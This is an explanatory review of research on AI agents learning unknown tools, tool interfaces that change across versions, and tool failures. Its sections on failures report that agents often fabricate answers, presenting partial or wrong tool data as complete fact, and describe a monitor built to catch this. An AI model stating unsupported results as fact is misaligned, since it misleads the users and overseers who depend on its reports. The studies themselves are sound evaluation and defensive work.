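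In *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model tries different arguments until a tool call succeeds, then writes a question that the call would answer. It favors questions that the agent gets wrong with the old documentation, since these reveal the most about what is missing. The model then rewrites the documentation, testing it on these questions, and the agent receives the new text and some worked examples.

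In one case the documentation listed `start_date` and `end_date` as required parameters, but the actual parameters were `from` and `to`, and they were optional. In response to the errors, Play2Prompt first left the dates out and eventually found the right names. When Fang and colleagues deleted half of the parameter descriptions from a set of function-calling tasks, GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt brought it back to 87.3%. With the documentation intact, Play2Prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.4% to 94.9%. These models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

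Practicing with each tool separately misses anything that appears only when an agent uses tools together or in a particular order. For example, an opening specialist tested on a single position returns a legal move in correct notation, so the test doesn't show that its advice will be random twenty moves later. The descriptions Play2Prompt wrote for the four chess specialists covered the input and output formats in detail. One included the alias `endgame_specialist`, but none explained that each tool plays well in only one phase. For the three tools of different strengths, Play2Prompt described the best tool more vaguely than the second best, and the agent always chose the second best. In search with ten tools, accuracy with Play2Prompt's descriptions was 15.8%, six percentage points lower than with the opaque descriptions.

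Practicing with every tool in advance can also use many tokens. In function calling with bare labels, Hallinan and colleagues found that Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens for exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it tested hundreds of functions, most of them irrelevant to the task. That comparison favors ToolObserver, since each task had its own tools. A company whose agents use the same twenty tools thousands of times a day would explore them once and could spread the tokens used over all those calls.

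Play2Prompt has a more basic problem with tools like the refund tool, which needs a charge identifier that the model can't guess. Fang and colleagues note that the method doesn't work when a parameter needs a long identifier or a login token that must come from another tool.

### Exploring first, and what newer models can do

Real servers have more rules than the simple Berkeley functions. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that use 11 real MCP servers, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. When it was published in August 2025, the best model, GPT-5, completed 43.72% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 29.44%. GPT-5 has had several successors since, so these scores don't show how well current agents perform.

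Luo and colleagues traced some of the failures to models not knowing the servers' particular rules, which they call the unknown-tools challenge. For example, models often gave the Yahoo Finance server the same start and end date, which it doesn't allow. The researchers then let two models use the tools freely before starting the tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate in browser automation rose from 23.08% to 30.77%, and Claude Sonnet 4's in financial analysis rose from 55% to 62.5%. Each gain amounts to three more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in browser automation, and GPT-4.1 did not improve in financial analysis. The experiment had too few tasks to show whether exploring first helps.

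Researchers have also tried training models to learn tools by using them. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) uses a stronger model to produce examples of trying out tools and correcting mistakes, then trains other models on those examples.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 of them. The agent is given 28 simulated tools for jobs such as managing files and checking networks. The names of the tools, parameters and output fields are random, as are the words that signal success and failure. In each episode, the agent attempts five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions per task.

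Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each completed all 20 episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 12 and GPT-5.4 only two, although both had completed all 20 when the tools had their normal names. GPT-5.4 failed because it gave up early, while it still had actions left. The ability to learn tools by trial therefore varies widely even among fairly recent models, and seems to depend partly on persistence. Reasoning matters too, since Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 55% of episodes at its lowest reasoning setting.

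In this benchmark the agent learns partly by making mistakes on purpose. A call with the wrong parameters returns an error that lists the right ones and their types. Nine of the tools take no parameters, so one call each is enough to see what they do. The other 19 need two calls, one to provoke the error and one to observe the behavior. Trying everything once therefore takes

$$9 + 2 \times 19 = 47$$

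calls. In the episodes it completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 81 actions on average, compared with 25 when the tools had their normal names, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 116 instead of 26. Most of that cost came early. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 42 actions for the first task and about six for the fifth, when five would have been enough.

These results are better than those from 2025, but the benchmark is easier than real life in some ways. Most of the hidden tools are familiar operations, such as listing a directory, which a model only has to recognize under a strange name. In this basic version, they also behave the same way every time. When Toh and colleagues added changing names, random timeouts and time limits together, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes and the best model completed a quarter. The tools also only answer queries, so a wrong call uses up one action but does no other damage.

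### Trying unknown tools on live systems

The main objection to learning by trial is that trials outside a sandbox can do harm. In their instructions for function calling, Hallinan and colleagues direct an agent that is unsure of a tool to guess plausible parameters, because "It is better to experiment than to fail to respond." That is reasonable for a function that computes an area, but if `function_3` sends money, the agent may find this out only after it has made a payment.

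ToolObserver's online mode adds to the danger because the agent repeats the same task until the tool descriptions stop changing. An agent learning the refund tool this way might pay the same customer several times. None of the experiments above measured this kind of harm; they scored agents on completed tasks, correct answers or good choices of tool.

The feedback may also arrive too late to learn from, or not at all. After the 25-cent refund, the tool reports success and an amount of 25. ToolObserver's editor treats a function's description as accurate if the call succeeded and produced the expected output, so it would leave the faulty description unchanged. Evidence of the mistake comes days later, when the customer complains, probably to someone who doesn't know about the agent. The finance department waits until the end of the month to reverse refunds that lack a ticket number. If a search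 tool silently drops a passage, the agent may never find out that the passage existed. The offline mode avoids this problem by supplying correct answers, but in live work a person would have to produce them.

The agent could practice in a test account, where refunds move no real money. It could refund 25 against a test charge of 6000 and check the remaining balance. A balance of 5975 would show that the tool takes amounts in cents, while 3500 would show that it takes them in dollars. However, a test system reproduces only what its builder thought to include. Nobody in the finance department reviews test refunds, so the agent would not discover the ticket rule. Similarly, a test index with a hundred documents won't show how a search engine ranks millions.

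Another option is to allow only trials that read data. This suits search tools, because the agent can try many queries on the live system without changing anything. Reading can also reveal some facts about tools that write. For example, the agent can infer the unit of a refund from the original charge. But reading would not show that giving "fraudulent" as the reason for a refund puts the customer on Stripe's block lists. The agent also has to know which tools only read, and MCP's read-only label is optional and can be wrong. Some search tools upload every query to a remote server, so a harmless-looking lookup can leak private data.

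An agent can avoid trials by learning from logs of calls that people or other agents have already made. ToolObserver's editor only reads records, so in principle a company could give it last year's transactions. But logs cover only what somebody has already tried, and a new tool has none. An agent can also learn old mistakes from them. If a thousand requests for $25 each led to a 25-cent refund marked "succeeded", the log would look like good evidence that the tool counts in dollars. Linking each refund to any later complaint would correct this, but somebody has to connect the refund and complaint systems first.

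If none of these is available, the agent can sometimes run a very small trial and check the outcome, ideally with a person's approval. A refund of 1 on the $60 charge costs the shop at most a dollar, and the remaining balance shows which unit the tool uses. This method only works for actions that can be done on a small scale, which rules out actions like deleting a customer's account.

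## Interfaces that change

When developers update a tool, what an agent has learned about it by reading or by trial may no longer be true. Interface drift is any change in a tool's description, parameters or behavior.

A tool's description or parameters can change, for instance when a developer renames a field. Its behavior can also change while the description stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives the example of DBHub, a server that lets agents query databases. Version 0.22.2 let a call change data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call, and nothing relevant in the description differed. A tool can also disappear. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) told users of its MCP server that if a common tool was missing, GitHub had probably merged it into another or dropped it from the default configuration. Two weeks later, GitHub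 (2025) merged several code review tools into one, `pull_request_review_write`.

A conventional program breaks when a tool it calls is renamed, because its calls are fixed. An agent usually receives current tool descriptions at the start of each run, so it can adapt to a change they mention. It is more vulnerable when something from before the change is still in use, such as a system prompt that names a removed tool, a program the agent wrote last month, a call waiting for approval, or notes from earlier runs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that these notes become invalid when an interface changes, and that developers rarely track which version a note refers to.

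### How quickly MCP servers change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for twelve weeks. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% by the end. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to updates that broke compatibility, because the most common failures were "bad request" and internal server errors. But the error codes alone don't establish why a server failed, and some owners may have abandoned theirs.

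The researchers also examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Between the servers' first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so 54.6% changed in total. Later versions also tended to have more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions.

An agent's owner can keep an old version of a server that runs on their own machine. The operator of a remote server decides when to update it, and the agent's owner may not find out.

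### How updates affect agents' scores

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues simulated updates to 123 servers with 1,272 tools, because many real old versions no longer ran. Claude Opus 4.5 chose among 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and edited each server's code while trying to keep its existing functions working. Another model generated tests to check the result. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions after three and five rounds of changes. A language model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The table shows the average grades of seven of the models.

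| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost about one point on the ten-point scale. This is a drop in average grade and doesn't mean the agents failed 14% more tasks. The weakest models hardly changed, but they were doing badly to begin with. All of these models have stronger successors, which the experiment didn't cover.

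For the three strongest models, adding a tool lowered the grade most, by 0.96 points. Adding a tool and revising the descriptions of related tools lowered it by 0.90 points, rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. However, in these simulated removals Claude Opus 4.5 moved the tool's essential function into another tool, which a real developer may not do. The figures are approximate because when a server had undergone several kinds of change, the researchers divided the effect equally among them.

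A more informative tool description can make an agent perform worse. In one example, a user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original ticket tool, the agent searched by city name and got every train between the two cities. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked them up and searched between just two stations, so it missed trains that used other stations. Its grade fell from a perfect score to 5.

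Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B with outdated examples in tool descriptions, renamed parameters and additional, similar-looking tools. Here too, the added tools caused most of the errors. Many of the resulting calls were visibly invalid, for instance because they lacked a tool name. When a program listed what was wrong with such a call and let the model correct it, accuracy on 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, repeating the request raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%. Correcting invalid calls this way can't help when a call is valid but has the wrong effect.

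MCPEvol-Bench measures how hard the updated servers were to use, so it isn't clear that change itself was the problem. Liu and colleagues write that the updates disrupted the agents' stable workflows, but each agent started its task with no experience of the earlier version, so it had no workflow to disrupt. The experiment may also favor the original servers, since the researchers wrote the tasks for those and kept only tasks that the original tools could solve.

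A smaller test with real software supports this explanation. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4's average grade was 7.56 with the current versions of the servers and 12.3% lower, at 6.63, with 50 historical versions. The real updates therefore seem to have helped the agent, if anything, although Liu and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem. In both tests, grades fell when the server differed from the one the tasks were written for.

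### A correct call with the wrong result

A badly timed update can also turn a good call into a harmful one. The `create_repository` tool in GitHub's MCP server has an optional `private` parameter. According to GitHub's documentation for version 1.4.0, released in June 2026, omitting this parameter makes the new repository private. In version 1.3.0, the same omission made the repository public, and the description mentioned no default. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference without creating real repositories by running both versions against a local program that recorded the requests.

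They show how a call written for one version can run on the other. A typical case would go like this:

1. The agent gets the tool list from a server that runs version 1.4, and learns that repositories are private by default.
2. A user asks for a private repository named "project-x". The agent sends only the name, which is correct under version 1.4.
3. The call waits for a person's approval. Meanwhile, an operator returns the server to version 1.3, perhaps because of an unrelated bug.
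4. The person approves the call, and the harness sends it to the server. Version 1.3 accepts it and creates a public repository.

Neither the model nor the person made a mistake, and the call is valid in both versions. An MCP call contains the tool's name and arguments but doesn't identify which version's description the model received. MCP's version numbers refer to the protocol, not to the tools. When the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions and the initialize step, GitHub (2026) told users that the main software kits remained compatible with the old way of connecting. Calls have no similar protection when a tool's defaults change.

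With this tool, the harm occurs only when a call written for the new version runs on the old one. In an ordinary upgrade from 1.3 to 1.4, a repository meant to be public would become private, which is inconvenient but exposes nothing. However, operators sometimes undo an update, and both versions may run behind the same address during a gradual rollout. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version and distributed calls among them at random. Every call based on the 1.4 description that reached a 1.3 copy requested a public repository.

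Notifying the agent's software of the update may not prevent the error. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol called a tool invented for the test and relied on the default recipient. While the call was waiting for permission, the server changed the default and sent a notice that its tools had changed. The software left the call unchanged, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient.

These tests show that the failure can happen with real software and ordinary operations, but not how often it happens, because Kim and Kang deliberately chose releases with important changes.

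### Keeping a call with its version

The simplest protection is to send `private: true` even when that is the default, because both GitHub versions then create a private repository. Sending an argument explicitly doesn't help if the other version ignores it. An older release of Microsoft's Azure server, for example, always enabled public network access for the service it created and had no working option to disable it. Explicit arguments also don't help if the meaning of a value changes. If the refund tool switched from dollars to cents while a $25 refund was waiting for approval, the customer would get 25 cents.

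Version pinning means running a call only on the version it was written for. This prevents the mismatch, but the call fails once the operator retires that version, and the agent then needs a new call and a new approval. An old version that stays available may also lack security fixes, such as the one that made DBHub enforce its read-only mode.

Kim and Kang propose a more flexible method, formation-consistent dispatch, where "formation" is the moment at which the model generates the call. It works as follows:

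1. The software records which implementation each tool description came from, including its configuration.
2. When the model generates a call, the harness attaches this record to it. The model doesn't see the record and can't change it.
3. The harness may also record one other version as a permitted successor. It does so only if a person has reviewed that version as a replacement, or an analysis of its code shows that this particular call would stay within its approved effects.
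4. The original version runs the call if it is still available. If the operator has fully retired it, the recorded successor runs the call instead. If there is no permitted successor, the call fails, and the agent has to generate a new one from the current description.

The researchers compared this method with three simpler rules. They prepared six approved calls for private repositories under version 1.4, three with `private: true` and three without it. They then retired version 1.4, so only version 1.3 could run the calls.

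| Rule | Explicit calls completed | Calls without `private` completed | Calls needing new approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Block every call to the other version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Allow every call to the other version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

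The new method completed the three safe calls and stopped the three unsafe ones. If the agent had included `private: true` in all six, however, allowing every call would have worked just as well and needed no new approvals. Formation-consistent dispatch has the advantage that it doesn't rely on the model to identify which defaults might change. Six calls to one tool are enough to show how the rules differ, but not how much the method would help in practice.

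The method also takes considerable work, because someone has to write and review a code analysis for each tool or review each successor by hand. The four analyses in the study handled 29 of 32 releases without changes. The other three releases needed manual review because the developers had reorganized the code. The server's operator also has to cooperate, because the method controls which version runs each call. A company whose agent uses somebody else's remote server can't impose the method, but its agent can still send explicit arguments.

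### Repairing programs after an update

Agents also write programs that call tools, and these programs can stop working correctly when a tool is updated. A model asked to repair one may produce a program that runs without errors but still gives wrong results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied how well a test before release catches these faulty repairs (*Accepted but Wrong*, 2026). They used 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the SQLite database shell, so their evidence on agents' tools is indirect. In one example, Python's `sum()` began to return a slightly more accurate total, which no longer matched the totals stored in a company's ledger.

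The study has 73 tasks, including seven controls that the updates didn't affect. Each task has a program that worked on the old version and a requirement that stays the same. In the main experiments, each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and use hidden tests to find the wrong ones.

They then measured how many wrong repairs would pass a visible test. One version of the test used only typical inputs. Another added one edge input, which the researchers wrote from the release note to test the changed behavior. They got the expected results by running the old program on the old version. In a later experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments.

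| Wrong repairs tested | Passed with typical inputs | Passed with one edge input added |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong choices, first menu | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| All wrong choices, larger menu | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| All wrong choices, menu with added lookalikes | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Whole programs by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Whole programs by Qwen3.6-35B | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Whole programs by GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

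The edge input caught most of the wrong repairs that typical inputs missed, without blocking any additional correct ones. On the first menu, Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs passed the typical inputs in 98 of 456 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna's did in 22. With the edge input, these numbers fell to 24 and 7. The percentages for the menus depend on which wrong options the researchers included, so they don't show how often a model's repairs fail.

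GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model rather than OpenAI's flagship, was the strongest model in the study. In 208 attempts at whole programs, it wrote only 23 incorrect programs that ran cleanly, but about half of those passed even with the edge input. A stronger model's mistakes may be rarer and harder to catch, though the evidence is weak because the 23 programs involved only nine of the documented changes.

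A single edge input can also miss errors close to the one it tests. The lookalikes in the third menu gave the same results as the old program on typical inputs, and 16.8% of the wrong ones still passed with the edge input. Some of them had a limit that was slightly wrong, which one test value didn't reveal.

A model can write the edge inputs instead of a person. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to three per task from the release note and the requirement, without seeing the program, and only 7.0% of wrong repairs on the first menu passed with these inputs. When only the inputs for which the model judged that the old result was still required were kept, the share that passed rose to 15.7%, because the model had wrongly excluded many of the inputs that exposed the change.

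The method needs a release note and a working copy of the old version. A remote tool may offer neither, because its operator can change it without notice and the old version is then gone. An agent's owner could watch for such changes by saving some read-only calls with their results, then repeating the calls regularly. This works only for calls whose results should stay the same, such as a request for the details of a completed order.

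## Errors that are reported and errors that are not

A tool can fail during a task even when the agent understands it, and the agent may get no sign of the failure. In a loud failure, the call returns an explicit error, as when Stripe's interface rejects a refund larger than the amount left on the charge. In a quiet failure, the call appears to succeed but returns wrong or partial content, as when the medical search tool returned papers from 2024 in response to a request for papers from 2020.

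An agent deals with a failure in up to four stages: it notices the problem, changes its plan, recovers by completing the task another way, and tells the user about anything it couldn't do. It can fail at one stage and still manage another. For example, it may notice that a database is unavailable but not find a second source. If it reports this, the user can get the data elsewhere. A single score for completed tasks doesn't show which stage went wrong.

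Researchers study these stages with fault injection, which means deliberately causing chosen tool failures. Companies can also use this method to test an agent before release.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured several of the stages separately. In each of 24 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, an agent worked through several user messages on a simulated system, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel booking service. A program between the agent and its tools caused one fault per trial. The three loud faults were a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a call rejected as if a parameter had been renamed. In the one quiet fault, the call succeeded but the program altered the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

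The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version with extended reasoning and one without. They ran 1,920 trials, of which 1,694 counted. In the other 226, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result of the affected call as a problem. It was given the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. Its judgements matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded.

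| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures overall and 58.8% of the quiet ones. The first row matters for reading the second number, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the other trials, the wrong value itself caused a reaction in only about

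$$\frac{58.8 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 44\%$$

of the trials that would otherwise have passed without comment. The same calculation gives 88% for loud failures.

The three faults that produce error messages call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often, so the message itself seems to alert them. To notice a wrong value without an error message, an agent has to compare it with something, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier copy of a list. Sometimes it has nothing to compare the value with, and a stock price that is 20% too high can look ordinary. A careful person would probably have missed some of these unreported faults too.

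Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. Only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 received this line, and the share of wrong values they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Measuring recovery

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated system ended in exactly the state that the same model had reached without a fault. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model couldn't do the task anyway. But a model's choices are partly random, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. An agent might, for example, word a message differently. So an agent unaffected by the fault would still count as recovered in only about 63% of trials.

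The 60.4% for wrong values therefore doesn't mean that agents failed to recover in the other 40%. For a rough estimate, suppose that unaffected runs match a fault-free run 63.3% of the time and affected runs never do. The share of unaffected runs is then about 95% (60.4 / 63.3) after a wrong value and about 63% (39.9 / 63.3) after a missing tool. The first figure is indistinguishable from 100%, since the 63.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 53.1% to 73.2%. Only the missing tool clearly did damage, though the other faults may have done some that this measure is too noisy to detect.

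The measure also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it, the account doesn't change, so the trial can still count as recovered.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed a fault and in 55.7% when they didn't. This comparison mixes different faults, and wrong values are both the hardest to notice and among the least damaging to the final state. For the same type of fault, agents that noticed recovered more often, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically clear once Kraishan also accounted for the model. The experiment therefore can't show that noticing leads to recovery.

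### Wrong answers stated as fact

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined the final answers agents gave users. They built 30 tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell, and injected nine types of fault. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it. A language model graded every final answer as correct, an honest failure or fabricated. An honest failure reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result, while a fabricated answer stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. The table covers 2,100 runs with faults.

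| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so two agents with similar success rates can differ a lot in how safely they fail.

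The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When it denied permission, only 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure.

In one task, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The fault cut the result to half of the rows and gave no error. The agent added those rows correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750, so about a third of the revenue was missing. Rechecking the sum against the rows the agent had received would not have revealed the mistake. To find it, the agent would have needed information from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the database table.

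"Fabricated" is a broad label for this. The 32,000 came from real data, and the agent made up only the claim that it covered all rows. The fabrication rates also include any wrong answers the agents would have given without a fault. But the 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data. Of the 324 runs it covers, the fault never occurred in 17 and changed nothing in another 84, for instance because the result had only one row. If all the fabricated answers came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate there would be about 56%.

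In another experiment, the researchers kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and varied only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. This is better evidence than the comparison between fault types, because the fault types occurred in different sets of tasks.

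Agents rarely questioned bad data. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it and bases its answer on it. Repeating the call would not have helped much, because the fault in these runs was permanent.

Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value helped only when the tool reported an error. Fabrication after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete can follow this instruction and still report a wrong total.

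### Whether reasoning helps

These two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. In Kraishan's, the versions with extended reasoning detected faults less often than their counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points on average and by as much as 16.6 points for Qwen3. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

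But the experiments compared different things. Kraishan compared two versions from each model family, and the version without extended reasoning could still write a few sentences between calls. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agent with and without such sentences. A model that only writes a few sentences before each call would therefore count as non-reasoning in Kraishan's experiment but as reasoning in Kaynar's.

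The studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan's judge looked for a reaction in what the agent wrote right after the fault, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. A model with extended reasoning may work through the problem privately and then make a different call. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, which fits this explanation. But that measure also counts an agent that overlooks a wrong value and moves on to its next step, since its next call differs from the last one. Kaynar and colleagues graded only the final answer, so it didn't matter whether the agent had mentioned the problem earlier.

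Extended reasoning made no clear difference to recovery in Kraishan's trials. Similarly, removing written reasoning barely changed the share of correct answers, from 45.6% to 45.5%. Reasoning may help an agent avoid a false claim without helping it find the right answer. These results give some evidence for letting an agent write out its reasoning, but none that the reasoning version of a model is safer when tools fail. Kraishan's comparison can't settle the question for reasoning models in general, because it covered only three pairs of models and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

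### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to catch fabricated answers before they reach the user. Their early version asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. The final version does most of the checking in ordinary code:

1. The code extracts the main values from the answer. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, it recomputes the result from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
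2. For other answers, the code searches the tool outputs for the stated values and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. A language model looks at whatever remains and checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

When an answer is rejected, the agent is told what to correct and may revise it once. The second check is lenient and would accept an answer with one genuine value and several invented ones.

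With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code accounts for only part of this improvement. Once an error has appeared, the monitor also has Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents, follow the run and send corrections. This takes an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. When only the code checked the final answers, 54.7% were correct and 13.4% were fabricated. The benefit also varied by model. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of fabricated answers fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

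The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, it never intervened because there was no error message to trigger it. Recomputing a total from half of the rows gives the same wrong total that the agent reported, so the code would accept the 32,000 in the revenue example.

### Wrong results that anyone could spot

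The models in those two experiments were mostly small or mid-sized. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. A fault was either an error message or a wrong output, and it either cleared when the agent tried again or was permanent. To succeed after a permanent fault, the agent had to use another tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem.

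Each model was tested with a standard prompt and with one that warned it about tool failures. The table shows the task success rates for two of the models.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Error message, clears on retry | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
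| Wrong output, clears on retry | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong output, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 70.0% of tasks when there was no fault. Its success rate across the four kinds of fault averaged 31.2% with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the warning. All three models have stronger successors.

Scores for wrong outputs were low even though the researchers made these outputs easy to recognize. A tool might report −5 items in stock, or return the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. The models could surely have identified such errors if asked. With the warning, which told the agent to consider whether the returned values made sense and to stop if no tool could do a required step, scores for wrong outputs rose by 19 to 37 points for these two models. So part of the problem was that agents didn't check the outputs, or acted as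 if they weren't allowed to reject them. Both prompts also told the agent to take every fact from a tool and never to substitute its own knowledge, which may have made it less likely to question an absurd result.

Kraishan's instruction to check each result had no effect, and the honesty instruction didn't help with partial data. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference from the ToolMaze warning. A reminder to check is useful when the error is visible, such as a negative stock count, but half a table can look complete. The ToolMaze warning was also more detailed, with instructions on what to look for and what to do next.

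Software can do some of this checking too. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a method that attaches a note to a suspicious tool result, describing the problem and listing tools that could help. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with wrong outputs, run with four DeepSeek and Qwen models, success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, according to a summary in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). The method alerts the agent to errors that would otherwise go unreported, but only those a program can recognize.

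A wrong value can also spread into later calls. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools to search. In some runs, the researchers replaced a needed tool with one that returned an error, one that returned a wrong value without an error, such as a refund status of "tuna", or one that did a different job. Across four models, agents used the wrong value as an argument in a later call 42.2% of the time (55.9% for GPT-5.4), but they never used an error message this way.

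GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of these tasks when all the tools worked and 11.4% under the worst conditions, where the researchers replaced blocked tools with a mix of error messages, wrong values and misleading tools, and left only the longest route to the answer open. Wrong values account for only part of that drop, because GPT-5.4 completed about 30% when the one remaining route was not chosen for its length. When the researchers blocked the same tools and varied only the kind of replacement, wrong values lowered accuracy more than error messages or misleading tools did.

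### Retrying, switching or stopping

Once an agent knows about a failure, it has to choose whether to retry the call, switch to another tool, or stop and report the problem. Random fault injection is a poor test of this choice because the result depends on whether the fault happens to clear. Chance can make an agent that retries everything look good and one that sensibly retries once look bad.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance which response each task requires. In the first scenario, the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In the second, the program blocks that tool for the whole task but leaves an equivalent one available, so the agent has to switch. In the third, it blocks every usable route, and the agent should stop. The underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly, so the researchers used the third scenario only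 for training, and the paper's scores don't show whether agents know when to give up.

They also tested seven open models on ten groups of ordinary tasks with random faults added. The test was severe, since each call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to a limit per task. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

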